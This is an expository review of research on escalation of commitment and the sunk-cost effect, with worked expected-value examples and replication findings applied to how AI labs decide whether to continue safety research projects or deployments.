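# Escalation of commitment in AI labs

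## What escalation of commitment is and when persistence is reasonable

Escalation of commitment means continuing or increasing investment in a failing course of action for reasons other than its future prospects. It can happen when someone who has put money, time or effort into a course of action gets bad news and must choose whether to carry on. Kelly and Milkman's encyclopedia entry, *Escalation of Commitment*, gives two examples of this choice. A manager with an underperforming employee can pay for more training or hire a replacement, and an investor in a foundering start-up can put in more money or invest it elsewhere.

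Barry Staw introduced the idea to management research in his 1976 paper "Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy," which reported that people put more money into a failing investment when they had chosen it themselves. Researchers have since looked for the same pattern in wars, bank loans, a world's fair and the careers of basketball players.

AI labs, the companies that develop AI, face this question with both safety techniques and deployment. Safety techniques are methods meant to make an AI system's behavior safer or to reveal whether it is safe. A lab's researchers may spend years on a technique before anyone learns how well it works. If the lab holds on to a weak technique, it wastes research effort and may trust a system that it should not. Deployment means making an AI system available to users. By the time warnings about a product come in, it may have users, revenue and public promises attached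 to it. If the lab keeps a harmful product in use, much of the damage falls on other people.

Products also stay in use simply because they make money. A company that keeps selling a harmful product because it expects to profit is basing its decision on its own future prospects. That may well be wrong, but it is a different problem from escalation, and advice to ignore past spending won't fix it.

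*Escalation of Commitment Behaviour* (Rice, 2010), a doctoral thesis that reviews the field, found conflicting definitions throughout, with "success", "failure" and "escalation" itself poorly defined. Its abstract describes the behavior as continuing with a course of action despite negative feedback. By that definition, a scientist who repeats a failed experiment because the equipment was faulty is escalating. Kelly and Milkman reserve the term for cases where objective evidence indicates that continuing is unwise, and they add that putting more resources into a failing investment is often the best thing to do. Their stricter definition is more useful because the broader one doesn't distinguish mistakes from ordinary perseverance, but it requires some standard for what counts as unwise.

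### The forward-looking rule

In standard economic theory, sunk costs should not affect the decision to continue a project. A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no decision can recover, so it is the same whether the project continues or stops. The project should continue only if its expected future benefit, minus the remaining cost, exceeds the value of the best alternative use of the resources. The expected benefit is the average across possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

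Suppose a lab has spent 40 units on a safety technique, where a unit might be a month of one researcher's time. Finishing the work would take 10 more. The researchers now put the chance of success at 15%, and success would be worth 50 units. The expected value of finishing outright is 0.15 × 50 − 10 = −2.5 units, so the lab should not simply continue to the end.

It may not have to decide about all 10 units at once, though. Say the first 2 buy a test that shows whether the technique will work. If the result is bad, the lab stops and saves the other 8. If the result is good, which happens 15% of the time, the lab spends the 8 and gets the 50. Continuing as far as the test is worth

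0.15 × (50 − 8) − 2 = 4.3

Option value, the worth of keeping a project alive to learn more before deciding, makes the bet better even though the technique is no better. Finishing the project breaks even at a 20% chance of success, whereas continuing only to the test breaks even at a little under 5%. So a project can look quite unpromising and still deserve one more small experiment.

The decision also depends on what else the staff could be doing. If they could produce 5 on another project that needs them now, the lab should still stop, because 5 is more than 4.3. If the other project can wait, the lab does better to run the test first and move the staff only if the technique fails, which has an expected value of 0.15 × 42 + 0.85 × 5 − 2 = 8.55. None of the figures above depends on the 40 units the lab has already spent.

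The value of 4.3 depends on two conditions. First, the lab must stop when the test goes badly. If its managers would find a reason to spend the remaining 8 anyway, the project's value is back at −2.5. Second, the test must be able to tell a working technique from a useless one. If a useless technique would pass half the time, the value of continuing falls to 0.15 × 42 − 0.85 × 0.5 × 8 − 2 = 0.9. "We are continuing in order to learn" is therefore a good reason only when someone can name the result that would end the project. Such a condition, fixed in advance, is called a stopping rule.

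The forward-looking rule sometimes favors finishing a project that the lab should never have started. If the chance of success in the example rises to 30%, finishing outright is worth 15 − 10 = 5. The lab will have spent 50 units in total for an expected return of 15, which makes the project a poor one overall, but the lab should still finish it if the staff have nothing better to work on.

*Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and colleagues, 2021) models the corresponding mistake with an agent that behaves as if quitting carried a charge of λ × C, where C is the total already spent and λ is the strength of the bias. An agent with λ = 0 follows the forward-looking rule and will sometimes abandon a project partway. If the lab in the example can only finish or stop, it stops without the bias, because −2.5 is worse than 0. With the bias, it compares −2.5 with −40λ and finishes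 whenever λ is above 0.0625, so an imagined penalty of just over one sixteenth of past spending reverses the decision. If the lab had already spent 400 units, a penalty of just over one part in 160 would be enough, so the same slight bias becomes more dangerous as projects grow.

### When past spending carries information

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that attention to past spending is rational, rather than a bias, in a broad range of situations, because of what the spending reveals, because people have reputations to protect, or because money and time are limited. This challenges the arithmetic less than it seems to, since on their account the numbers in the calculation, such as the chance of success and the remaining cost, may themselves depend on how much money and time a project has already taken.

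McAfee and colleagues model a project whose total cost is uncertain. At any stage, the next unit of spending has some probability of completing the project, given that it is still incomplete. Statisticians call this probability the hazard. If completion is worth V and the hazard is h, the next unit of spending costs 1 and brings an expected h × V, plus the value of any chance it creates of succeeding later. The decision then depends on how the hazard changes as spending increases. They observe that the size of the past investment is irrelevant only when the hazard is exactly constant, which they consider a rather special case.

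A changing hazard can favor either continuing or stopping. Suppose a document is equally likely to be in any of ten drawers, opening a drawer costs $1, and the document is worth $5. The search is not worth starting, because finding the document takes 5.5 drawers on average. But someone who has already opened two empty drawers should continue, because finding it among the remaining eight takes only 4.5 more on average.

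In the other search, a research method has a 50% chance of being sound. If it is sound, each trial has a 20% chance of success, and if it is unsound, no trial will succeed. A trial costs 1 and success is worth 20, so a trial is worth running as long as its chance of success is at least 5%. That chance starts at 10%, but each failure makes it more likely that the method is unsound. After five failures, the next trial's chance of success is just below 5%, so the researcher should stop.

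McAfee and colleagues hold that, other things equal, greater investment usually implies that success is closer. This seems right for a bridge, or for software with a clear specification, because the remaining work shrinks as people do it. It is much less obvious for research. When nobody knows whether an idea works at all, heavy spending with little to show for it is evidence against the idea, as in the search with the doubtful method. Work on a safety technique tends to involve both engineering and research. Building the tools is engineering, and each month of effort brings them closer to completion. Whether the finished tools will reveal anything useful about an AI system is a research question, and repeated failures should count as evidence that they won't.

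McAfee and colleagues also argue that a large loss may raise the option value of continuing a project. A manager can learn from the loss that the project's results vary more widely than anyone had supposed. Wide variation is attractive to a manager who is free to quit, because quitting limits the damage from bad outcomes without limiting the gains from good ones. The logic is sound, but managers could use it to excuse almost anything, and it fails if they will not actually quit.

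Limits on time and money work differently. A team that switches techniques needs new tools and skills, and it produces less for a while. The less time the team has left, the less time it has to make up for this. Similarly, a lab that has used most of its budget may be able to afford the 10 units of funding that would finish an old project, but not the first 50 units of a better one. Past spending matters here because it has changed what the lab can do next. The forward-looking rule already accounts for this in the value of the best alternative, so a careful manager will not count it a second time.

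Limited memory can also make it reasonable to count sunk costs in a project's favor. Baliga and Ely (2011), in *Mnemonomics*, agree that a rational agent with no limits on information processing should ignore sunk costs. But someone who has forgotten why a project once looked good may still remember how much went into it, and a large sum suggests that the reasons were strong. Their experiment lends the theory some support. Organizations face a similar problem when the people who began a project have left. If those people wrote down their reasons, though, their successors can check whether the reasons still hold instead of inferring their strength from the amount spent.

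IESE Business School's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025) describes work by Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie. They suggest that people often have no settled preference between two options, and that once people choose one, they have good reason to stick with it because going back and forth is wasteful and confusing. This seems right when the options are nearly tied, but it doesn't justify continuing a project that has clearly fallen behind the alternatives.

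The same article contrasts Concorde with Apple's Lisa computer. Britain and France kept funding Concorde, a supersonic airliner, as evidence mounted that it could never make a profit. The Lisa, which launched in 1983 at $10,000, failed, but Apple reused its windows, menus and icons in the Macintosh a year later. The comparison is a fair reminder to count what people learn from a failed product among its benefits. It is a weaker argument for persistence, because anyone who picks examples in hindsight can find a failure that led to something useful.

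A broader defense treats much of the supposed fallacy as a learning strategy. People who drop a project at the first setback never find out whether their original judgment was good, while those who persist learn something they can use later. Defenders of this view point out that people in experiments take longer to give up when feedback is noisier, and that the sunk-cost effect (being more willing to continue because more has already been spent) tends to shrink or disappear when people can learn as they go. They add that clear cases of businesses seriously harming themselves this way are surprisingly hard to find. In *Is sunk cost fallacy a fallacy*, a discussion of the argument on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected to counting the wish to prove oneself right as a rational motive, since the decision was already either right or wrong. Another reading in the same discussion is that people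 make the mistake earlier, by never re-planning, and would calculate correctly if they did.

Learning probably explains some of what looks like escalation, but it cannot easily explain a result from Guenzel's study of corporate acquisitions. Chance increases in the cost of an acquisition made buyers 8 to 9% less likely to divest the business later, even though such increases carry no information about whether it is worth keeping.

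The boldest defense is a philosophy paper, Doody's *The Sunk Cost "Fallacy" Is Not a Fallacy*, which argues that it can be perfectly reasonable to continue a project because of the resources one has put into it. As social creatures, people may reasonably want others to be able to tell a plausible story about them in which they have not suffered "diachronic misfortune", which is roughly having one's earlier efforts come to nothing. If Doody is right, a research lead who keeps a hopeless technique going to protect such a story may be acting reasonably, but the lab is still paying for work with no prospects. This is still escalation, because the definition concerns the reasons the investment continues, and applying it need not imply that the research lead's private motives are foolish.

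### Telling escalation from persistence

From outside, a lab that escalates can look identical to one that persists for good reasons. Staw and Jerry Ross defined an escalation situation as one in which a course of action is incurring costs, people can withdraw or persist, and the consequences of either choice are uncertain. In *The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon*, Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues object that the literature never established how a project could be both uncertain and failing. Following an earlier paper by Bowen, they argue that bad news can show a project is failing only if the decision-maker already had a credible criterion to judge it by.

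A computer model of a project manager who makes no errors of judgment can still generate the sort of spending that observers commonly label escalation. As spending produces its first benefits, the manager combines them with the original forecast to update the total benefits expected from the project. The manager becomes more willing to spend when that total rises and less willing when the estimated total cost rises.

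Their real-world case is EXPO 86, the 1986 world's fair in Vancouver. Its projected cost rose from $78 million to $1.5 billion, and its estimated operating loss was more than $300 million. Staw and Ross treated the fair as a prototype of escalation, driven by the provincial premier, William Bennett, who had staked his career on it. Bennett told Radzicki and colleagues that the fair was also meant from the beginning to win international attention, promote tourism and Pacific trade, and leave the city with a developed site and better infrastructure. If so, the operating loss does not show that the fair failed. But a politician defending an expensive project has a strong incentive to remember its goals as broad, so planning documents from before the costs rose would be better evidence than an interview.

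Bowen's position seems too strong if it implies that nobody can misjudge an uncertain project. People can have evidence that puts the chance of success at 15% and act as if it were 60%. But the demand for a prior criterion is a good one because it guards against the most tempting error in this area, working backward from a bad outcome. In the worked example, if there is no better use for the staff, continuing to the test is the correct decision, yet 85% of the time the lab spends 42 units and the project fails. An observer who heard only about those cases would see a lab that received bad news, spent more and lost it. A lab that wrongly pushed on to the end would succeed 15% of the time and look far-sighted.

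A correlation across many projects between heavy past spending and reluctance to quit can also mislead. Sponsors tend to drop weaker projects early, so the ones that survive to absorb large sums are disproportionately those that had good prospects all along. Sponsors will then be more reluctant to quit the projects they have spent the most on, even if they ignore past spending when they decide.

To call a case escalation, one needs to establish four things:

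1. The bad evidence was available when the lab decided to continue.
2. The people who made the decision knew of it.
3. A better alternative existed.
4. The reasons for continuing looked backward.

Whether information was available is mostly a matter of dates, and this rules out criticism based on results from a year later. Whether a manager knew about a problem is harder to judge. As Kelly and Milkman note, people who have committed themselves to a choice seek out information that supports it and give too little weight to the rest, so the commitment itself may leave a manager sincerely unaware of a problem. A warning that the manager received and dismissed should count as known, while one that stayed with a junior employee points to a failure of communication, which may be just as serious but needs a different remedy. Stopping counts as an alternative, but a critic has to include its downsides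 and cannot compare a real project with an ideal replacement.

A lab's reasons for continuing are the hardest part to establish. Sometimes people state them outright, in a message about how much the team has already put in or how bad it would look to stop. More often they offer forward-looking reasons, and one can ask whether they would find those reasons convincing if someone else had started the project. One can also ask whether the lab, as a newcomer, would take the project on today at its remaining cost and present chance of success. If it plainly would not, and switching costs do not explain the difference, backward-looking reasons are probably the explanation. Without such evidence, a critic may still show that a lab continued for too long, but an honest misjudgment of the odds would explain that equally well.

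## Sunk costs and closeness to completion

The most familiar backward-looking reason for continuing a project is the money already spent on it. In 1981, when Congress was due to review funding for the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, Senator Sasser argued that ending the project "at this late stage of development" would waste the funds already invested. He was arguing both that the government had spent a great deal and that the waterway was well on its way to being finished. Past spending should not affect the decision, but being nearly finished may be a good reason to continue, because such a project usually needs little more money. Researchers have spent decades trying to work out whether people respond to past spending or to closeness to completion.

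### The theater tickets and the radar-blank plane

*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) reports ten experiments, only one of which involved people's own money. A ticket seller at Ohio University's theater randomly charged the first 60 people who wanted a season ticket either the normal $15 or a price reduced by $2 or $7, supposedly as a promotion. The researchers excluded six people who were buying as couples and collected the other buyers' color-coded ticket stubs after each performance. Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for those with the $2 discount and 3.29 for those with the $7 discount. Over the last five plays, the averages were 2.28, 1.84 and 2.18, and these differences could easily have been due to chance.

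The design is clean because the groups differed only in what they happened to pay, but the result is weaker than it first looks. Arkes and Blumer used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. With the usual two-tailed tests, both comparisons would have fallen just short of significance. Saving $2 also reduced attendance as much as saving $7, which is odd if the pull of a sunk cost grows with its size. Perhaps any promotional discount makes a theater season seem less worth seeing.

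Their best-known questionnaire produced a much larger effect. Students imagined running an airline company that had invested $10 million in developing a plane that radar could not detect. When the project was 90% complete, another firm began selling such a plane, which was faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 chose to spend the last 10% of the research funds on finishing their own plane. A second group read about the same rival plane, but their company had not started building one, and an employee suggested spending its last $1 million of research funds to do so. Only 10 of the 60 students in this group agreed.

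Past investment also seems to make people more optimistic. Arkes and Blumer asked new groups of students to rate the plane's chance of financial success from 0 to 100. The average was 41 among students whose company had already invested and 34 among the rest. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the optimism led people to continue or resulted from their decision to continue.

Arkes and Blumer think that people continue because they do not want to appear wasteful. Stopping means admitting that the earlier money bought nothing, and spending more puts off the admission. In one test, students imagined that they had put two identical TV dinners in the oven, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, and that a friend had then canceled. Most did not care which dinner they ate, but 21 of the 23 who did care chose the $5 one. In another test, students imagined owning a printing company that could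 buy a bankrupt competitor's excellent press for $10,000. If the company had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 49 of 64 students would buy the press. If it had spent the $200,000 on a new press, only 43 of 81 would, although the competitor's press offered the same proportional improvement in speed.

Later evidence for the waste explanation is fairly good. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three scenarios from a 1996 paper by Arkes, under a plan that reviewers had approved in advance, and reproduced the original result in two. In one of those two, participants rated minimizing waste as their most important reason.

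A second explanation comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses. It holds that each additional dollar lost hurts less than the one before. If pain grew with the square root of the loss, for example, losing a first $1 million would hurt by 1 unit, while going from a $9 million loss to a $10 million loss would add only about 0.16. Someone deep in a losing project would therefore feel little extra pain from losing another million, but great relief if the project recovered. The two explanations are compatible, and prospect theory by itself does not explain why people count the old loss as part of the new decision.

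Studying sunk costs did not help students much. Arkes and Blumer asked students to choose between a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip that they expected to enjoy more. Both trips were already paid for and fell on the same weekend. About a third of students in an economics class picked the $100 trip, even though their textbook and lectures had covered sunk costs that semester. Psychology students did about equally well whether or not they had ever taken economics.

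### Separating money spent from work completed

The plane scenario has the same ambiguity as Sasser's argument. Millions of dollars had already been spent and the plane was nine-tenths finished, so either could explain why students wanted to continue.

Arkes and Blumer dealt with part of this problem. A plane that costs $1 million in total might be a cheap, inferior product, so they gave another group the start-from-scratch version with a price of $10 million. Again, 10 of 60 agreed to build it. But this version requires ten times as much new money, so it doesn't show what people would do with a nearly finished plane that had cost them nothing. Testing that would require a scenario in which a company inherits such a plane, say from a bankrupt firm, and must decide whether to pay the last $1 million. Closeness to completion would explain the students' choices if they finished the inherited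 plane as readily as their own, while past spending would explain them if they finished only their own.

In 1993, Conlon and Garland varied money spent and closeness to completion independently in a scenario about a research and development project. A project could have used up most of its money with much of the work left, or be nearly done after spending very little. People's willingness to invest seemed to depend mainly on what they were told about completion, and much less on what they were told about spending. Garland and Conlon repeated the test in *Too Close to Quit* (1998) with experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced MBA students. Completion mattered a great deal in all three groups, and the usual sunk-cost effect did not appear.

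This greater willingness to continue because a project is nearly finished is called the completion effect. It is reasonable when the remaining cost is low and the finished product is worth having. In the plane scenario the remaining cost is low, but the plane would be slower and less economical than one already on the market, so people who choose to finish it may simply want to finish things.

Not everyone agrees that completion explains the whole effect. *Looking forward and looking back* (Moon, 2001) analyzed responses from 340 people and concluded that sunk costs and the need to complete a project both push people to continue, separately and in combination. *The Effect of Goal Distance on Goal Value and Escalation of Commitment* (Ting, 2009) points out that high past spending in the older experiments went along with both progress toward the goal and hidden information about the payoff,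 so some apparent escalation may be people continuing to find out more.

Research on actual software projects also favors closeness to completion as an explanation. Researchers compared four theories of why such projects escalate, and measures drawn from all four helped identify the escalated ones. Closeness to completion did best, correctly classifying over 70% of the escalated projects and over 70% of the others. But projects that go on longer also tend to get closer to completion, so closeness may be partly a result of escalation.

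The clearest evidence that past spending matters by itself comes from decisions where nothing remains to be completed. The theater tickets are one example, since a $15 ticket was no nearer to completion than an $8 one. Guenzel's study of corporate acquisitions is a better one. It used chance increases in cost from deals where the buyer pays with a fixed number of its own shares, so a rise in the stock market between the binding agreement and the closing makes the same business more expensive. The effect did not appear in deals that fix the price in dollars, where the market cannot change the cost this way, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *How sunk costs affect firms’ investment decisions*. The sunk-cost effect therefore probably exists outside the laboratory, but it is hard to say how much of the reluctance to quit in experiments about unfinished projects comes from it.

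### How large and how reliable the effect is

The larger of two meta-analyses, which pooled 98 effect sizes from research published between 1976 and 2013, separates decisions to use something already paid for from decisions to continue a project. Across both types, people with higher sunk costs leaned toward the costlier option by about 0.50 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, roughly 69% of people with high sunk costs lean further that way than the average person with low or no sunk costs.

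The effect was 0.58 for decisions to use something and 0.44 for decisions to continue a project, a difference that could be due to chance. Time seems to matter differently in the two cases. People feel less pressure to use a ticket as time passes after they pay for it, which fits the fading effect in the theater's second half-season. In project decisions, the effect was larger when a long time passed between the first and later investments. Much else may change over that time, including how close the project is to completion, and the researchers acknowledged that they could not separate sunk costs from other pressures to continue.

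Wang and Keil's *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* (2007) pooled 20 experiments and found a large effect, which was stronger for information technology projects than for others. Their earlier *A Meta-Analysis of the Sunk Cost Effect on Project Escalation* (2005) found that results varied between experiments by more than sampling error would explain. Software projects are the closest in these experiments to the work of an AI lab. But participants were responding to written scenarios, and the difference between IT and other projects could come from how the experimenters wrote them. Researchers have also pooled evidence on other causes of escalation, as in a broader 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues.

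Researchers have also repeated individual experiments. *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, a project in which many laboratories ran the same set of studies, included a question about going to a football game in freezing weather with a ticket that was free or paid for. Across 36 samples and 6,344 people, the sunk-cost effect was one of ten effects, out of 13 tested, that replicated consistently, and it varied little between sites. This is strong evidence about what people say they would do with a ticket, but much weaker evidence about projects.

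Time matters more than money for many research teams, but the evidence on how time already spent affects decisions is less settled. In 2001 Soman reported that people choosing between projects were influenced by money they had already spent but hardly at all by time. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, repeated the experiment with 821 Americans online. They found an association of 0.23 for money and 0.32 for time, compared with 0.32 and 0.02 in Soman's study, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). They did find a difference between time and money in Soman's other scenario, about theater and concert tickets, but it was smaller than Soman's.

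The sunk-cost effect has replicated less well for effort. FORRT's *Sunk‐Cost Effects on Purely Behavioral Investments*, an entry in a replication atlas, reports that Otto tried three times in 2010 to reproduce the effect Cunha and Caldieraro had found for effort alone, and failed each time.

The most serious doubt is whether people act in real decisions as they say they would in hypothetical ones. In *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) gave participants a real two-stage investment task. The more people had invested in the first stage, the less likely they were to invest again, which is the opposite of the sunk-cost effect. The researchers did find the usual effect in hypothetical scenarios. According to *Still in search of the sunk cost bias* (2020), an earlier version of the work, even participants who showed a strong bias in the scenarios showed the reverse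 in the real task. One explanation is loss aversion, since people who have just put a large sum at risk may be especially unwilling to add to a possible loss.

Studies of other real decisions have given mixed results. Friedman and colleagues built a computer game in which players paid to sail to islands and dig for treasure, and most players ignored what they had spent on the voyage when deciding whether to keep digging. Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro sold a water purification solution to households in Zambia at different prices and found no consistent sign that people who paid more used it more. Bogdanov (2026), however, cites several recent experiments with real choices that found a robust effect of past spending. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, a 2025 preprint, describes the behavioral evidence as limited and inconsistent.

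Most of the participants were also students. In the larger meta-analysis, effects in project decisions tended to be smaller for non-students, although the difference was not statistically significant. Only three samples in that part of the analysis came from non-students who were highly familiar with economic decisions, so 0.44 is not a reliable estimate of how biased a research director is. The acquisitions study found a fairly modest effect, and it is more relevant because it involved experienced people and large sums.

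### What is sunk in an AI lab

None of these experiments took place in an AI lab, so any claim about how sunk costs affect AI labs is an inference. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, an essay on gwern.net, argues that the convincing examples of sunk-cost bias are mostly organizational and probably have non-psychological causes, such as competition. A lab with rivals could continue a project because of competition. Working out which costs are sunk is easier, because it follows from the forward-looking rule and does not depend on experiments.

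The computing power used in past training runs is sunk, and so are the years that staff have spent on a technique. A computing contract that the lab can neither cancel nor resell is also sunk, even if some payments are still to come. But past work often leaves behind tools, data and skills that can lower the cost of what the lab does next.

Suppose a lab is choosing between an old safety technique and a new one that are equally useful and equally likely to work. Either would take 20 staff-months from scratch. The lab has already spent 14 staff-months on the old technique and, thanks to what it built, needs only 8 more to finish. If none of that work helps with the new technique, continuing saves 12 staff-months, which is a good reason to persist. But if the data and some of the tools carry over, the new technique might take only 11 staff-months, and continuing saves just 3. A slightly higher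 chance of success could then justify switching to the new technique.

A reusable asset favors the old project only to the extent that it is less useful elsewhere. Excellent infrastructure that would serve any similar project equally well does not help a lab choose between them. The 14 months spent on the old project matter only through what they produced, and a lab can check how much of that is reusable by asking the people who would do the new work which parts they would use.

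The printing-press experiment suggests that a lab that has just built its own tool may also turn down a cheap and better one from outside, because adopting it would make the recent work look wasteful. How often labs do this is unknown, but the mistake would be easy to overlook because it can happen without anyone funding a failing project.

Claims that a technique is "almost working" are harder to assess than the completion figure in the plane scenario, where students read that the project was 90% complete and could take this as a fact. A research team can count the problems it has solved, but it doesn't know how many are left, and even one remaining problem may prevent the technique from ever working.

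When people have no better measure of completion, they may judge it by spending. A team that has used 9 units of a 10-unit budget can easily feel 90% done, although the budget was only a guess about how much work there would be. If so, sunk costs could keep a project going even if Conlon and Garland are right that people mainly care about completion. This is a conjecture, and Conlon and Garland could not test it in their experiments because they told participants how complete the project was.

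A lab can at least compare a team's estimates over time. Suppose a team says in January that it needs 6 more staff-months, spends 6, and then says it needs 6 more. It may have learned a lot, but by its own account it is no closer to finishing. One slipped estimate is normal in research, but a series of them is good evidence that the lab can't rely much on the team's claim that the project is "almost working".

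A technique may be as close to completion as claimed and still not be worth using once finished. The radar-blank plane was 90% complete, but a better one was already for sale. Similarly, a simpler method may do the same job as a safety technique. This issue later arose with sparse autoencoders, small networks meant to make a model's internal activity interpretable.

The people best placed to judge a technique's prospects are often the ones who have invested the most in it. In the earlier worked example, finishing the project outright broke even at a 20% chance of success, and the true chance was 15%. If these people overestimated the chance by 7 percentage points, as in the plane scenario, they would put it at 22%, and a lab could follow the forward-looking rule exactly and still fund a project that it should stop.

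## Personal responsibility and the need to justify a decision

The people who have put the most work into a project are often the ones who proposed it, and stopping would mean admitting that they were wrong. They may continue in order to show themselves or others that the original decision was right, which is called self-justification. Self-justification and the sunk-cost effect usually both favor continuing, but changing who decides can separate their effects, because a new manager inherits the same past spending but has no earlier decision to defend.

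### Staw's investment experiment

Staw tested the effect of personal responsibility in a 1976 experiment with 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois. The students read a case about a company with falling profits, including ten years of financial results for its two divisions, consumer products and industrial products. Some students, acting as a financial executive, gave $10 million of research and development money to one of the divisions. They then read about the next five years and divided another $20 million between the two divisions however they liked. Other students made only the second decision, after reading that another financial officer had made the first.

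Staw also varied the results. In one version, the division that had received the $10 million returned to profit while the other continued to decline. In the second, the funded division declined further while the other improved. This made four conditions, and in each Staw measured commitment by how much of the $20 million participants gave to the division funded first.

After bad results, students who had chosen the division themselves gave it $13.07 million on average, while those who had inherited the choice gave it $9.43 million. After good results, the averages were $9.18 million and $8.35 million. Responsibility added $3.64 million when the division had done badly and only $0.83 million when it had done well, which makes sense if the students were trying to prove themselves right. The case for self-justification depends on the gap between those two figures. That gap was statistically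 significant, but the effect was smaller than the separate effects of responsibility and results.

Giving $13.07 million to the failing division may not have been a mistake. Even students with no decision to defend gave a division more after bad results than after good ones, perhaps because they thought a struggling business needed research money more. Staw had no correct answer to compare against, so he could show that responsibility changed people's decisions but not that it made them worse.

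### Other explanations for the effect of responsibility

Prospect theory can explain escalation even if people have no wish to justify a decision. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that pain grows with the square root of the loss. A sure loss of $10 million then hurts by about 3.2 units, while an even chance of losing $20 million or nothing hurts by only 2.2 on average, so people will gamble to get back to zero. But the company in Staw's case had lost the same money whoever made the first decision, so prospect theory explains the effect of responsibility only if people do not feel a predecessor's loss as their own.

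Prospect theory also implies that people will continue more readily when the possible outcomes are framed as losses rather than gains. Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, found this pattern in a card game played for real money. *Framing and self-responsibility modulate brain activities in decision escalation* reports the opposite, with more escalation when the outcomes were framed as gains. In that experiment, responsibility alone made no significant difference, but it changed the effect of the framing.

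A simpler explanation is that people choose what they think is best. A student who picked consumer products presumably thought it was the stronger business, and five bad years may not have changed that opinion completely. Some of the students who inherited the decision would have picked the other division. Comparing the two groups therefore cannot separate the effect of responsibility from that of opinion, and some earlier experiments had found that initial preferences accounted for the whole effect of responsibility.

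Doerflinger and colleagues designed their game partly to separate the effects of responsibility and preference. Participants played a version of poker against a computer and repeatedly chose between paying points to reveal another card and quitting with their remaining points, which affected their pay. In the first experiment, the computer made the early investments in half of the rounds. The 51 participants were more likely to keep investing after their own early decisions than after the computer's, even accounting for their chance of losing. In two further experiments, the researchers also measured preferences and found that preference and responsibility each made people more likely to continue.

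In those two experiments, people were also more likely to continue after their own investments than after investments that an algorithm had chosen optimally. This is good evidence of a bias, since an optimal earlier investment is, if anything, a better reason to continue. The stakes were small, with a maximum bonus of €7.80 in the first experiment. People who weren't responsible for the earlier investments were also more likely to abandon rounds that were worth playing. A lab that gives a project to someone who wasn't responsible for its earlier decisions may therefore reduce the risk of continuing too long but increase the risk of stopping too early.

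Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, pooled the research on proposed causes of escalation and compared the theories behind them. They found that preferring the initial option slightly increased escalation, but they judged this effect too weak to account for the effect of responsibility. They also found no difference in escalation between experiments in which participants made the first decision themselves and experiments that only told participants they had made it. If preference were the main cause, participants who made the decision themselves should have escalated more, because most of them would have picked the option they liked.

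They took this as a reason to doubt the preference explanation. As Doerflinger and colleagues point out, it is an equal problem for the self-justification explanation, since people who only read that they made a decision have little to justify. The experimental literature as a whole therefore supports an effect of responsibility more firmly than any particular explanation for it.

Real decision-makers may be much more personally invested in a choice than students making decisions for a fictional company. Sleesman's *When it comes to decisions, breaking up is hard to do* describes several studies in which entrepreneurs tended to persist with failing ventures when they saw the business as part of themselves. A researcher known mainly for one safety technique could be in a similar position. If so, experiments with students may underestimate how hard it is for that researcher to give the technique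 up, though nobody has measured this in an AI lab.

### Repeating the experiment

Attempts to repeat Staw's result have often failed. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, ran only the condition in which people had made the first decision and received bad results. They observed no escalation. Some participants cut the failing division's funds, and the rest gave the two divisions about the same amount. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, ran a Polish-language version with 365 people. Participants invested more in the more promising projects.

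*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) closely followed Staw's materials and procedure with 400 people online. The table shows the average amount, in millions of dollars, that participants gave out of $20 million to the division that had received the first investment.

| Who made the first decision | Results | Staw | Dhanda and colleagues |
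|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Bad | 13.07 | 8.41 |
| The participant | Good | 9.18 | 11.49 |
| Someone else | Bad | 9.43 | 6.99 |
| Someone else | Good | 8.35 | 9.02 |

Responsibility still mattered in the newer experiment, with an overall effect of 0.41 standard deviations. But people gave more money to a division after good results than after bad ones, which reverses Staw's finding. Responsibility added $1.42 million after bad results and $2.47 million after good ones. The difference between these amounts could easily be due to chance, but if people were justifying their earlier choice, responsibility should have added more after bad results. The pattern fits better with people continuing to think well of whatever they had picked.

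People who had chosen a failing division reduced its share to less than half of the money, but they reduced it less than newcomers did. In a lab, a research lead with the same bias might respond to bad results by trimming a technique's budget when someone new would have cut it deeply. This would be easy to miss, because the lead could truthfully say that the bad results had led to a cut.

Dhanda and colleagues also repeated a much simpler test, in which people imagined betting a friend $10 that a bus would soon arrive. Some participants had made the bet themselves, and others had taken it over from someone else. An earlier experiment had found that responsibility made people more willing to continue the bet, but the repeat, with 568 participants, did not. The effect of responsibility seems to depend a good deal on the situation, and nobody can reliably say when to expect it.

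### Basketball players and draft order

Evidence from real organizations is scarce. Camerer and Weber (1998), in *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment*, found only four field studies that compared many decisions. In one, supervisors' evaluations of employees depended on whether the supervisors had hired them. In another, entrepreneurs who had started their business put more money into it than those who had bought theirs. A third linked banks' write-offs of bad loans to changes of management. Camerer and Weber argue that all three could reflect honest differences of opinion. A supervisor who hired someone presumably thought highly of that person from the start, and evidence can take a long time to change that view.

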